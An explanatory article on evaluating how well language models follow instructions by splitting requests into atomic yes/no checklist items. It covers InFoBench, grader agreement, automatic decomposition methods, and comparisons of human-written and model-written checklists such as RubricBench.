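# Scoring Instruction Following with Checklists of Atomic Requirements

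## What a requirement checklist is and why evaluators use one

A requirement checklist is a set of short yes/no questions for grading a large language model's response. Each question checks one condition the response must meet. A person or a second language model answers the questions one at a time, and the evaluator turns the answers into a score. Researchers mostly use checklists to measure instruction following, which is how well a model does what the user asked, including any conditions on content, length, tone or layout.

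The usual alternative is an overall judgment, in which a grader either rates the whole response, often from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two responses. Both methods are hard to apply when a response gets most of the request right. Suppose a user wants ten hotel reviews of one sentence each, and the model writes ten reviews, but one has two sentences. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical five-point scale on which a 4 means a mostly accurate response with slight errors or minor omissions, and a 3 means a response that lacks critical details or contains inaccuracies. One grader could reasonably treat the extra sentence as a slight error and give a 4, while another could reasonably give a 3 because the user set the length explicitly. *InFoBench* notes that graders find it especially hard to agree on responses that meet only part of a request.

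Even when graders agree on the number, a developer learns little from it. A response could get a 3 because it has only nine reviews or because it has no summary at the end. A choice between two responses shows which one the grader preferred but not why, and both may have missed the same condition. The grading work also grows quickly, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. With a checklist, the evaluator grades each model's response on its own.

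### Writing, grading and combining

The evaluator first splits the request into requirements, the separate conditions that a response must meet, and writes each one as a yes/no question, or item. A grader then reads the response and answers every item. Finally, the evaluator combines the answers, most simply by taking the share that are yes. A good item is atomic, meaning that it tests one condition and splitting it further would serve no purpose. Many recent papers call such a checklist a "rubric", the general word for any written set of grading criteria, and sometimes give each item a weight.

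One request from InFoBench shows the steps at work. The user asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must open with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary of the general sentiment and main points must follow. Qin and colleagues split this request into eight items, which in shortened wording are:

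1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review just one sentence long?
4. Are five reviews positive and five negative?
5. Does each review begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Does the summary have two sentences?
8. Does the summary capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

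Suppose a response meets every condition except that the seventh review has two sentences and the summary has three. Items 3 and 7 receive a no and the other six a yes, so the response meets 75% of its requirements. If the evaluator requires every item to pass, the response fails. Under either rule, the developer can see that the model failed only the sentence-count requirements and handled the hotels and sentiment correctly.

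Qin and colleagues instruct graders to answer no for even a minor deviation. In this example, a single two-sentence review makes the answer to item 3 no, even if the other nine reviews meet the requirement. Graders no longer have to argue over whether the response deserves a 3 or a 4. The drawback is that a response with one overlong review gets the same answer on item 3 as a response with ten.

All eight items cover explicit requirements, which the user stated. A request also carries implicit requirements, which a competent reader would infer. Someone who asks for reviews from ten different customers presumably expects ten different opinions, but none of the eight items clearly rules out repeating the sentence "I enjoyed my stay" under five customer numbers. The hotel request spells out nearly everything, while a request for a research report may leave most of what makes a report good unsaid.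 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2025 set of expert-written criteria for research reports, of which 39.4% are implicit.

### What a program can check and what needs judgment

A short program can check some items without a reader. It can count the lines that begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, which settles item 5 and most of item 2. Items 3 and 7 are nearly as easy, although a program that splits text at full stops will miscount the sentences in a review that mentions "Dr. Patel". Items 4 and 8 require judgment. A guest who writes that the room was exactly what the price had led her to expect may be pleased or complaining, and a program can't determine which by counting words.

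Researchers have built separate benchmarks, or standard test sets, for the two kinds of item. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 types of condition that a program can verify, and IFBench later added 58 more. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares nine instruction-following benchmarks and classifies three as program-checked and six, including InFoBench, as relying on written criteria. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds. Half of its benchmark consists of format conditions from IFBench, all of which a program checks. The other half has 10,003 written items on matters such as tone, persona and scope. Programs decide 2,044 of these, about a fifth, by checking format markers, word counts or required phrases, and a language model has to grade the remaining 7,959.

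A condition that is easy to check may still be hard to meet. Across 14 models, Xu and colleagues found that responses satisfied 37.5% of the individual format conditions and 90.6% of the written items. Much of the gap comes from the difference in what is required, since the format conditions include things like placing a keyword at an exact word position, while the written items resemble what users ordinarily ask for. Program checks are attractive wherever they apply because they return the same result every time, but a benchmark with only program checks would leave out most of what people want from a response.

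### Judges, and how far graders agree

A program cannot check every item, so a person or a language model has to answer the rest. Human graders are slow and costly, so most evaluators now use a judge, a language model that receives the request, the response and one or more items and returns a verdict on each item. Evaluators also use judges to assess a response as a whole, but then the judge has to decide for itself what counts as a good response. In *The Rules of the Game*, another survey, Liu, Jin and colleagues warn that judging prompts without explicit criteria can produce unstable or biased assessments. A checklist narrows the judge's task to a series of small questions, though the judge may still answer them incorrectly.

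One common test of graders, human or machine, is whether they agree with each other. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same answer, can mislead because some agreement arises by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each says yes to half of them. If they answered independently, we would expect both to say yes to 25 questions and both to say no to another 25, so chance agreement is 0.5. If they actually agree on 80 questions, observed agreement is 0.8 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and a kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

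This form, Cohen's kappa, is for two graders. Qin and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa, which extends it to larger groups, for their three human experts. They also give the customary labels: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These boundaries are conventions, so a kappa of 0.60 is not meaningfully worse than one of 0.61.

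Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for checklists because most items pass. When Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses, any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of the items. But each judge passed about 90% of the items, and two judges that each passed 90% at random would already agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64. A grader who answered yes to everything without reading the responses would agree with a careful grader on about 90% of such items but would have a kappa of 0.

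### The InFoBench dataset

Much of this work follows the early example of InFoBench, which appeared in January 2024. It contains 500 requests and 2,250 checklist items, each a yes/no question. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for InFoBench Dataset*, each entry holds the request, an optional input text for the model to work on, the list of questions, and labels for each question. The labels cover five types of condition: content, language (such as a dialect or a grammatical style), style, format and number. A question can have up to three labels.

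The requests are divided into an easy set and a hard set. The 252 easy requests come from an earlier collection and average 2.74 items each. Qin and colleagues had the 248 hard requests written for the purpose, across 72 subject areas from biology to event planning. These are more than three times as long as the easy ones and average 6.29 items each. The easy set also has a hotel request, for a questionnaire to help guests write reviews, which shows why the group wanted harder requests. It yields only three items, one of which is whether the questionnaire is helpful to guests, and graders may well disagree about what "helpful" means. About two thirds of the conditions in the easy set concern content, while those in the hard set are spread more evenly over the five types.

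Qin and colleagues report results as the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), the share of all items in the test set that receive a yes. Of the six models run on the full dataset, a version of GPT-4 scored highest, at 89.4%, with an earlier GPT-4 as judge. The breakdown by requirement type is more informative than the total because it shows that all six models did best on content and style and worst on number and language conditions, which average ratings would not have shown. The models are long out of date, but researchers can produce the same breakdown for current ones.

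The dataset's designers acknowledge that it has limits. Human experts graded responses to only 50 of the 500 requests, so the evidence on whether graders agree more about items than about ratings comes from a tenth of the dataset. The items also mainly cover what the request states, not whether the response is truthful or harmless, so a model could earn full marks on many requests with a fluent but false answer.

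### Older relatives and present use

Teachers and examiners worked this way long before language models existed. In analytic marking of essays, the examiner gives separate marks for qualities such as argument, organization and grammar instead of one mark for the general impression. Chen and colleagues take three levels of detail from educational assessment: holistic grading gives a single verdict, analytic grading scores several dimensions, and atomic grading records only whether the work meets each criterion. Researchers in automatic summarization developed a similar method. In the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, annotators break several human-written summaries of the same text into small units of content and give more weight to units that more of the summaries share. They then score a new summary by the units it contains. A requirement checklist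 takes its items from the request rather than from existing responses, so an evaluator can write it before anyone has produced a good answer.

By 2026 the method was in wide use. Google Cloud's *evaluation overview* recommends "adaptive rubrics", a separate set of pass-or-fail tests for each request, and compares them to the unit tests programmers use to check small pieces of software. At Meta, He and colleagues collected 1,645 requests and conversations with human-written criteria, and used criteria of the same kind to train models as well as test them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reviews later research on this kind of training. Chen and colleagues list 28 benchmarks with written criteria, in fields that include medicine, law, finance and audio editing. They classify 10 of these as using atomic items and most of the others as scoring broader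 dimensions.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess instruction following, takes 21 of its requests from InFoBench. Xu and colleagues also use InFoBench's requests in the program-checked half of their benchmark, but they keep only the topics and replace the original conditions with ones from IFBench.

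## Splitting a request into atomic requirements

The eight hotel-review items were written by hand. For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues had a subject expert write a request and its items, and a second expert check them. The two kept working until they agreed that the request sounded natural and that the items were clear and atomic.

Many later projects use a language model to split the request. A researcher prompts the model with the request, some splitting rules and usually a worked example, and the model returns a list of yes/no questions. This is much cheaper, but the prompt has to specify things that two experts could settle in conversation. Published prompts differ on these, including whether unstated conditions count and how small an item should be.

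### Four sets of rules

*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of requests in six languages, has the strictest rule on where requirements can come from. The group told GPT-4o to take requirements only from the explicit wording of the request, tie each one to a specific part of it, and infer nothing. Each requirement had to cover a single, indivisible aspect. The group already had a list of the one to five constraints that GPT-4o had added to most of the requests, but they still split the finished requests because some of those constraints combined two requirements. For instance, "Maintain a neutral but informative tone" asks for both neutrality and information. Other constraints had changed in meaning when GPT-4o worked them into a fluent request.

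In *DecIF*, Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead prompt the model to find all the atomic requirements, including checks of factual accuracy and logical consistency and any other "explicit or implicit conditions". They use the resulting yes-or-no questions to filter generated training data, keeping a response only if every answer is yes.

*CoPrompter* (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who write long prompts at work and want to know which of their instructions a model ignores. A model first sums up the task in fewer than ten words, to preserve context that splitting the prompt might lose. It then breaks the instructions into the smallest possible pieces, keeping the exact wording and splitting at every comma. "Write a brief, friendly introduction" becomes "write an introduction", "make it brief" and "make it friendly". Finally, the model turns each piece into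 a question, using the original sentence as context, and the user edits the result.

*DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) uses one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to split the request and another to grade the response. Each requirement must be indivisible, and the paper adds a rule that meeting one requirement must not automatically meet another. Each requirement also gets a type, which determines how strictly the second copy grades it. If the request is to include the value 42, "approximately 42" passes if the requirement is typed as content but fails if it is typed as a number.

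### Where the rules conflict

Li and colleagues' guide for annotators includes the request "What color goes best with teal?" The guide accepts an item on whether the response names a color that pairs well with teal, but rejects an item on whether the response explains the choice, because the user didn't ask for an explanation. Hui and colleagues' prompt allows the model to add the second item if it treats an explanation as implied. If it does, the response "coral" would get full marks on the one-item list and half marks on the two-item list.

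The strict rule also has a drawback, because a bad response can meet every explicit requirement. Suppose a user asks for three science fiction books suitable for teenagers. Three invented titles could pass the items on number, genre and audience unless the grader thought to look the books up. An item on whether the books exist would catch the problem. Which rule is better depends on the use. Wrongly discarding a good response matters less when filtering training data, since the model can produce another. An item that no user asked for is a greater concern when comparing models, because it lowers scores for a reason that can't be traced to the request.

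Two of CoPrompter's rules are in tension. The splitting step forbids any rewording, while the question-writing step requires the model to capture the intended outcome rather than simply rephrase the piece as a question. In an example from the prompt, the user wants the methodology section written clearly, without jargon that could confuse readers. The final question is whether the section is "clear and free of technical jargon that could confuse readers". This is easier to grade than "clear" alone, but it combines two conditions, and a section can avoid jargon and still be badly organized.

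Splitting as finely as possible also conflicts with keeping items independent. For the request "Create a short, concise summary of the paper based on its abstract", Li and colleagues' guide approves four items: whether there is a summary, and whether it is based on the abstract, short, and concise. Nearly any summary that fails on "short" will also fail on "concise", so two of the four items measure brevity. Basta and Kaafar's rule would count against this, though their own worked example splits one request into four requirements and marks two of them as dependent on others.

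### Testing whether an item is atomic

Li and colleagues define an atomic item as one split as finely as possible while a grader can still assess it independently. An item that contains separable requirements therefore needs further splitting, but a split goes too far if the resulting parts can only be assessed together.

In practice, the most useful check is to imagine a response that meets only part of an item. Item 2 of the hotel list covers "exactly 10 hotel reviews from 10 different customers". A model could write ten reviews but attribute two of them to customer 4, and a no on item 2 wouldn't show whether the count or the customers were wrong. Item 4 combines a count of positive reviews with a count of negative ones, item 5 combines a word with a number, and item 8 combines sentiment with key points. So half of the eight items can be split further, even though two experts had agreed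 that the list was atomic.

A new item also has to make sense on its own. "Does it have two sentences?" covers one thing, but a grader who sees only that question can't tell whether "it" means a review or the summary. This matters most when a judge receives one item at a time.

Overlap is easier to miss. If passing one item guarantees passing another, the second adds no information about a response that passes the first. Any response that passes item 2 contains hotel reviews and therefore passes item 1. Any response with a two-sentence summary contains a summary, so item 7 covers item 6. The pairs still help when a response fails the stricter item, because they distinguish a summary of the wrong length from no summary, but the evaluator has to decide how to score items that depend on one another. Automatic splitting also produces more obvious duplicates. One of the eight prompt engineers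 who tried CoPrompter received two questions about attracting photographers, identical except that one ended "to engage with the app", and deleted the shorter one.

Finally, a requirement should be split only if the extra question is useful. Hui and colleagues turn "Write a four-line poem about Spring" into two questions, "Is the response a four-line poem?" and "Is the poem about Spring?" The first could be split again, into whether the response is a poem and whether it has four lines. Since they discard a response if any answer is no, this split wouldn't change which responses they discard, as long as the judge answers correctly. But a developer who wants to know whether a model can count lines would need the separate question about length.

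### Coarse and fine lists

The hotel request can produce lists of very different lengths. A coarse list might have two items: whether the response gives the reviews as the user specified, and whether it gives the summary as specified. The experts' list has eight. A fine list could have 21, by splitting items 2, 4, 5 and 8 into halves and repeating item 3 for each of the ten reviews.

The table shows the share of items that each of four responses would meet under each list. Each response has only the fault named, and the grader makes no mistakes.

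| Fault in the response | 2 items | 8 items | 21 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review has two sentences | 50% | 87.5% | 95% |
| All ten reviews have two sentences | 50% | 87.5% | 52% |
| Two reviews come from the same customer | 50% | 87.5% | 95% |
| One negative review is missing | 50% | 75% | 81% |

With two items, the evaluator learns only that something is wrong with the reviews. With eight, it can tell a problem with sentence length from a problem with the number of reviews. Only the 21-item list also distinguishes one overlong review from ten, but ten of its items check sentence length. It also penalizes the missing review four times, since the response has too few reviews, too few customers, too few negative reviews and no tenth review to check for length. If the evaluator requires a yes on every item, all four responses fail under all three lists, and the choice of list affects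 only the diagnosis.

A coarse item does leave the grader more room for judgment. With the two-item list, a grader could reasonably fail a response that repeats "I enjoyed my stay" under five customer numbers. The same response gets 100% on the 21-item list because none of the items rules out the repetition.

### Types of requirement

Sorting requirements by type helps the person or model splitting the request notice what is missing. If the list for a long request has five content items and nothing on format, it is worth rechecking. InFoBench, XIFBench and DIALEVAL each use five types, four of which they share.

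| Type | Example | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Discuss the effects of climate change | All three |
| Format | Present the answer as a list of questions and answers | All three |
| Style | Keep a respectful tone | All three |
| Number | Give three arguments | All three |
| Language | Write in Victorian English | InFoBench |
| Situation | Write as a parent explaining to a child | XIFBench |
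| Logic | Connect each conclusion to a reason | DIALEVAL |

Li and colleagues left out the language type because they wanted the same items to work in all six languages, and capital letters, alliteration and word counts don't carry over from English into Chinese or Arabic.

The boundaries between types are loose. Qin and colleagues label an item on whether the text provides a critique of van Gogh's *Starry Night* as both content, because of the painting, and format, because a critique is a kind of writing. One CoPrompter user noted that "it should sound exciting" could concern either content or style. Qin and colleagues allow several labels per item, but Li and colleagues have GPT-4o choose one in a fixed order, trying number and situation first and content last. The same item can therefore count as content in one benchmark and as something else in another, so a model's content scores on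 the two are not comparable.

### Requests that are hard to split

Vague words in a request stay vague after it is split. If the questionnaire has to be "helpful" to hotel guests, the checklist author can keep that word and accept that graders will disagree, or replace it with a narrower requirement, such as that the questionnaire cover the room, the staff and the location. The narrower requirement is easier to grade, but it would fail a good questionnaire built from open questions.

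CoPrompter marks such items as subjective and lets the user choose between different readings, which it illustrates with examples. For takeaways that should be "easy to remember", one reading is plain language and another is a memory aid, such as the 50/30/20 rule for dividing income between needs, wants and savings. The resulting items aren't always atomic. One participant replaced a question about engaging photographers "from all ages and backgrounds" with a question about whether the article says how the app is relevant to older photographers while also highlighting features for younger ones. The new question is much clearer, but it contains two conditions and no longer mentions backgrounds.

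A condition on every element, such as "each review", can become one item or one item per element. The table above shows the results of both options. Writing one item per element is possible only when the request fixes the number of elements. If a user asks for "some suggestions, each with a price", an evaluator can't write the separate items until the response exists. The evaluator could instead record how many suggestions have a price and set a passing level. In CoPrompter, an item's expected answer can be a number or a range, as well as yes or no.

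When a score counts yes answers, a prohibition has to be worded so that "yes" means the response complied, as in "Does the response avoid mentioning prices?" CoPrompter instead stores the expected answer with each question, so the question can be "Does the response mention prices?" with "no" as the correct answer. A larger problem is that a blank response passes every prohibition under either wording, so it can fail only on the other items.

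One of Li and colleagues' sample constraints illustrates the scope problem. The request is about the "5-second rule", the belief that dropped food is safe to eat if picked up quickly, and the constraint is to avoid urban legends "not related to the 5-second rule". If the splitter shortens this to "Does the response avoid urban legends?", a response that discusses the legend the user asked about will fail.

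Conditional demands need the same care. In a survey of 28 professionals who build applications on language models, Joshi and colleagues found that 15 had seen models fail at instructions for conditional actions, the same number as for format instructions. Suppose a hotel tells a model to apologize first if a guest's review contains a complaint. Splitting this into "Is there a complaint?" and "Does the reply apologize?" would be a mistake, because the first question tests the review rather than the reply, and the second would fail a normal reply to a happy guest. If the checklist writer can see the review, she can resolve the condition in advance and include the apology item only when there is a complaint. A condition on the response itself, such as "if you use an abbreviation, define it", can't be resolved in advance, so the item has to keep its "if". The evaluator then has to decide whether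 a response with no abbreviations gets a yes or whether the item is left out of the score.

A splitter can mistake a permission for a requirement. In Basta and Kaafar's worked example, the user asks the model to change a sentence from first person to third and keep its meaning, but says it "can paraphrase it or expand it" to improve the writing. Their splitter turned this permission into two items, one requiring paraphrase or expansion and the other requiring better prose. GPT-4 changed the pronouns correctly, kept the meaning and altered nothing else, so it failed both items and scored 50%. The first item, at least, penalized GPT-4 for not doing something the user had made optional.

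### Requirements that span a conversation

In a conversation, the splitter must also identify which turns each requirement applies to. Some requirements come from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. "Keep replies under 30 words" presumably applies to every reply, while "greet the customer by name" may apply only to the first. A user may also cancel an earlier requirement. If it stays on the checklist, the model would fail that item for doing what the user now wants.

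Basta and Kaafar's test on conversations shows that the scope of an item can matter a lot. They sampled 80 simulated phone calls between scammers and their intended victims, averaging 33 utterances each, and graded four models on seven instructions for the victim. These included staying under 30 words, keeping up a naive persona and opening the conversation by asking who was calling. A conversation's score is the average over its utterances, although the opening instruction concerns only the victim's first one. On that instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.0414 and GPT-4 scored 0.0417, and Basta and Kaafar conclude that models of any size are poor at taking the initiative.

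A simpler explanation may be that the evaluator applied an opening-turn requirement to the whole call. If a model asks who is calling only in its first turn, but is graded on that item in all 24 of its turns, it scores 1/24, or 0.0417. This would also distort the scores by instruction type. GPT-4's content score, 0.4375, is the average of its scores on this instruction and on giving plausible false information, where it got 0.8333. The paper presents weak content scores as a general limitation of the models, but for GPT-4 most of the weakness comes from this one item.

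### How well automatic splitting works

To check their lists, Li and colleagues had two annotators independently review the items for 60 requests, 10 in their original form and 50 with added constraints. The annotators judged 99.8% of the items to be explicit in the request, 95.9% to be atomic and 94.8% to have the right type. They also judged each list as a whole for completeness, and 93.3% of the lists covered everything the request stated, so about four of the 60 missed something. The annotators agreed with each other at least 95% of the time on each question.

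Omissions were a bigger problem than inventions, at least for a 2024 version of GPT-4o that was told not to infer requirements. The atomicity figure is harder to interpret because it depends on a guide that treats "short" and "concise" as separate requirements. The annotators reviewed finished lists rather than writing their own, so their approval shows only that the lists were acceptable, not that people would have split the requests the same way.

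Basta and Kaafar compare their automatic lists with the experts' lists in InFoBench, using the 50 requests that have human grades, 25 easy and 25 hard. They report an average of 5.4 automatic items per hard request, against 4.2 written by hand, and take this as evidence that the model splits requests more finely. However, the experts' average for the full hard set is 6.29. These 25 hard requests may be unusually simple, or the two groups may have counted differently. While the gap remains unexplained, it is unclear which method produces longer lists.

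They also tested whether the new lists lead to better scores, using four models' responses to each of the 50 requests. For each response, they compared the share of requirements met according to human graders with the share according to DIALEVAL. The two differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, against 13.1 for InFoBench's own automatic grader. On the hard requests, the correlation with human scores was 0.65 for DIALEVAL and 0.26 for the older grader. This large improvement could come from DIALEVAL's lists, its judge or its grading rules, all of which differ from the older grader's. Measuring the effect of the lists alone would require grading the same responses with both sets of lists, using the same judge and rules.

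The number of items is also a poor measure of how hard a request is. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, object to the common practice of ranking training requests by their number of constraints, because the count misses real differences in difficulty and doesn't show whether two constraints contradict each other. They instead measure difficulty by having a model attempt each request several times and calculating the share of attempts that pass. Their results on FollowBench, a benchmark that adds constraints level by level, fit the objection fairly well. Before their training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied every constraint 66% of the time at level 1 and 39% at level 5, but it did better at level 4 (49%) than at level 3 (45%). A checklist's length is an even weaker guide, since a list of 21 items may come from a demanding request or from a splitter that wrote the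 same question ten times, as with the hotel reviews.

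## Who writes the checklist

Almost anyone could write a fair checklist for a request as explicit as the hotel one. Most requests are less explicit, so the checklist depends on who writes it. The writer could be the person who made the request, an expert in the subject, a paid annotator, or a language model, with or without a person editing its draft.

### Five possible authors

Only the person who made the request knows what the response is for. A hotel manager might want the ten reviews to train her reception staff or to fill space in a website design, and the complaints have to be realistic only if they are for training. Her checklist requires only her time, but she has to be available to write it, and people who build a benchmark from thousands of logged requests usually can't ask the requesters. The manager will also tend to leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state, and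 she may think of others only when she sees a response that breaks them.

A domain expert knows what a good response must contain even if the user didn't think to ask for it. Someone who asks about a headache may not know that certain symptoms call for a doctor, but a physician would expect the response to mention them. Writing these criteria takes a lot of expert labor. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or about 185 per physician.

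Experts don't always write good items, and they can misjudge how much each item should count. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, reviewed the expert-written checklists in several benchmarks before using them. They dropped the chemistry part of one because its items were vague or hedged and demanded inconsistent levels of numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's expert-written responses don't score highly on its expert-written checklists. Either the physicians expect more of a response than they would write themselves, or some of their items matter less than they thought.

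Paid annotators cost less than physicians and can cover a wider range of requests, but they don't know the user and may fall back on general ideas of quality such as completeness. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a polite email saying that the user has no partners yet and will follow up later. The human-written checklist included items on the completeness of the information, and a judge using it preferred a long email that brought up language practice sessions to a short one that said what the user wanted.

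A model can write a list on almost any subject in seconds, for next to nothing. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reports that these lists are usually sensible but generic and under-specified. An item such as "Is the response clear and complete?" fits any request, so it does little to separate one response from another. Models did better when they were shown existing lists for similar requests. A model trained on human lists came close to their wording, but its lists were less useful for grading than those from models shown examples.

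The remaining option is for a person to edit a model's draft. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool for doing this. GPT-4 reads a developer's prompt and suggests yes/no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as a prompt for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best agrees with those marks.

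Nine practitioners tried EvalGen, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggested criteria matched what they wanted. One said, "I get writer's block when thinking about what assertions to write". The practitioners typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Some suggestions were unusable, such as a criterion on how quickly the model responds, which nobody can grade from the text.

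Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help. On product descriptions written from Amazon listings, EvalGen's four checks, which used human-chosen criteria, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems were equally accurate, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of human input, because the researchers chose the criteria themselves after two of them had graded every output and seen the common faults.

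### What the author has to work from

The same author will write different checklists from different materials. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that collects published ways of generating checklists and sorts them into five methods. For each method, the table adds an example of an item the method might produce for the hotel request.

| Method | Material | Possible item |
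|---|---|---|
| Direct | The request, sometimes with a reference answer | Is each review just one sentence long? |
| Contrastive | Better and worse responses to the request | Do the ten customers express different opinions? |
| Inductive | Feedback on earlier work | Does the summary mention the most common complaint? |
| Deductive | Quality dimensions that an expert has fixed, such as fluency | Are the reviews free of grammatical errors? |
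| Interactive | Comments from people and models thinking aloud as they grade | Do the reviews sound like real guests? |

The direct and contrastive methods produce a new list for each request, while the others produce one list for a collection of responses. The items on that shared list would have to suit every hotel request in the set.

Sample responses can reveal gaps in a checklist that the request alone doesn't suggest. For example, the original hotel list didn't rule out identical opinions. But samples didn't help in Zhou and Tan's test on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard collection in which people have marked the better response. GPT-5-mini wrote the lists and GPT-5 graded the responses. With direct lists, the better response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With contrastive lists, it scored higher in 70 and lower in 16. The difference is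 too small to show that the samples made the lists worse.

In a second test, on 100 replies by researchers to their peer reviewers, one shared list worked better than a new list for each reply. Zhou and Tan used the checklist scores to predict whether a reviewer had changed the paper's rating after reading the reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, deductive lists reached 0.67 and inductive lists 0.63, compared with 0.59 for direct lists and 0.53 for contrastive ones. Tailoring the list may add little because similar things persuade reviewers from paper to paper.

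Readers tend to prefer tailored lists to fixed ones. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria after seeing both the question and the answer. On a five-point scale, raters gave these lists 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, against 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed list of nine dimensions. These ratings measure how the lists look to readers, not how well they grade. Whoever writes a list after seeing the answer can also choose items because that answer passes or fails them, which would make comparisons between models unfair.

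### RubricBench: people's lists against models' lists

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of checklists written by people and by models. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses, selected from existing datasets, in which people had marked one response as better. The requests cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Two annotators independently wrote a list for each request, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only criteria with consensus and removing any that seemed subjective or inessential. Most lists have four to six items.

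The annotators saw only the request, so they couldn't write items to favor the better response. But the group checked the finished lists against held-out responses to make sure the items separated good responses from bad ones, so responses may still have influenced the lists.

Seven judges then chose the better response in each pair under three conditions: with no list, with a list they had written themselves, and with the human-written list. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

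| Judge | No list | Own list | Human list | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

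Five of the seven judges gained less than five points from writing their own list. A human-written list added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, did better with a human-written list than any of the others did with their own.

People had the same trouble with a model's list, so the judges' grading ability doesn't explain the gap. On 100 of the pairs, two human graders chose correctly 92% of the time with the human lists, but only 61% of the time with lists from Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%, respectively, on the same pairs.

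The gap was widest on safety requests, where the better response is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash picked the better response in 25.3% of these pairs with its own checklists and 91.3% with human-written ones. One request asked for a sexualized description of a real singer's body. The human-written checklist required a refusal, while the model's required the details the user had asked for.

Two less extreme cases show the same kind of mistake. In one, the user wants generic Java code that converts SQL queries to the format used by the database system MongoDB and "handle[s] all the cases". No program could realistically do this. The human list requires the response to acknowledge this, define which queries it supports and implement those. The model's list requires particular software libraries and coding patterns that the user never mentioned, and treats "all the cases" as a condition to be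 met. The judge with the model's list therefore accepted a partial converter presented as complete, and rejected a response that admitted the limits and covered a subset.

In the other case, the user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human list requires the response to notice the missing information, avoid calculating from a guess and ask the user. The model's list checks whether the arithmetic is right, so the response that asked for the rate failed because it gave no number. The human list is also open to dispute, since some users would rather have an estimate with the assumption clearly stated, and the request doesn't rule that out.

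### Missing and unmatched items

Zhang and colleagues also compared the items in human lists with those generated by five published methods. Another model decided whether each generated item matched an item in the human list, meaning that both would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Recall is the share of human items that the generated list matched, and the unmatched rate is the share of generated items with no human counterpart.

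| Method | Average items | Recall | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, the best method, still missed nearly half of the human items. Its lead may come from starting with broad criteria people chose, but it also generates more than twice as many items as TICK.

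Taking more samples didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with 4 samples to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their own lists also made little difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two items drawn at random from each human list, and 85.3% with eight. If a model tends to leave out whether a request is possible, taking 32 samples may only add more items on topics such as software libraries.

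Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rate the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched item can still be a good one. Suppose a human-written item requires five positive and five negative hotel reviews, and the model splits it into two items. Neither accepts and rejects the same responses as the original, so a strict matcher would count both as unmatched and the human item as missed. A valid item could also be unmatched if only one of the two annotators thought of that requirement and it was left out of the merged list.

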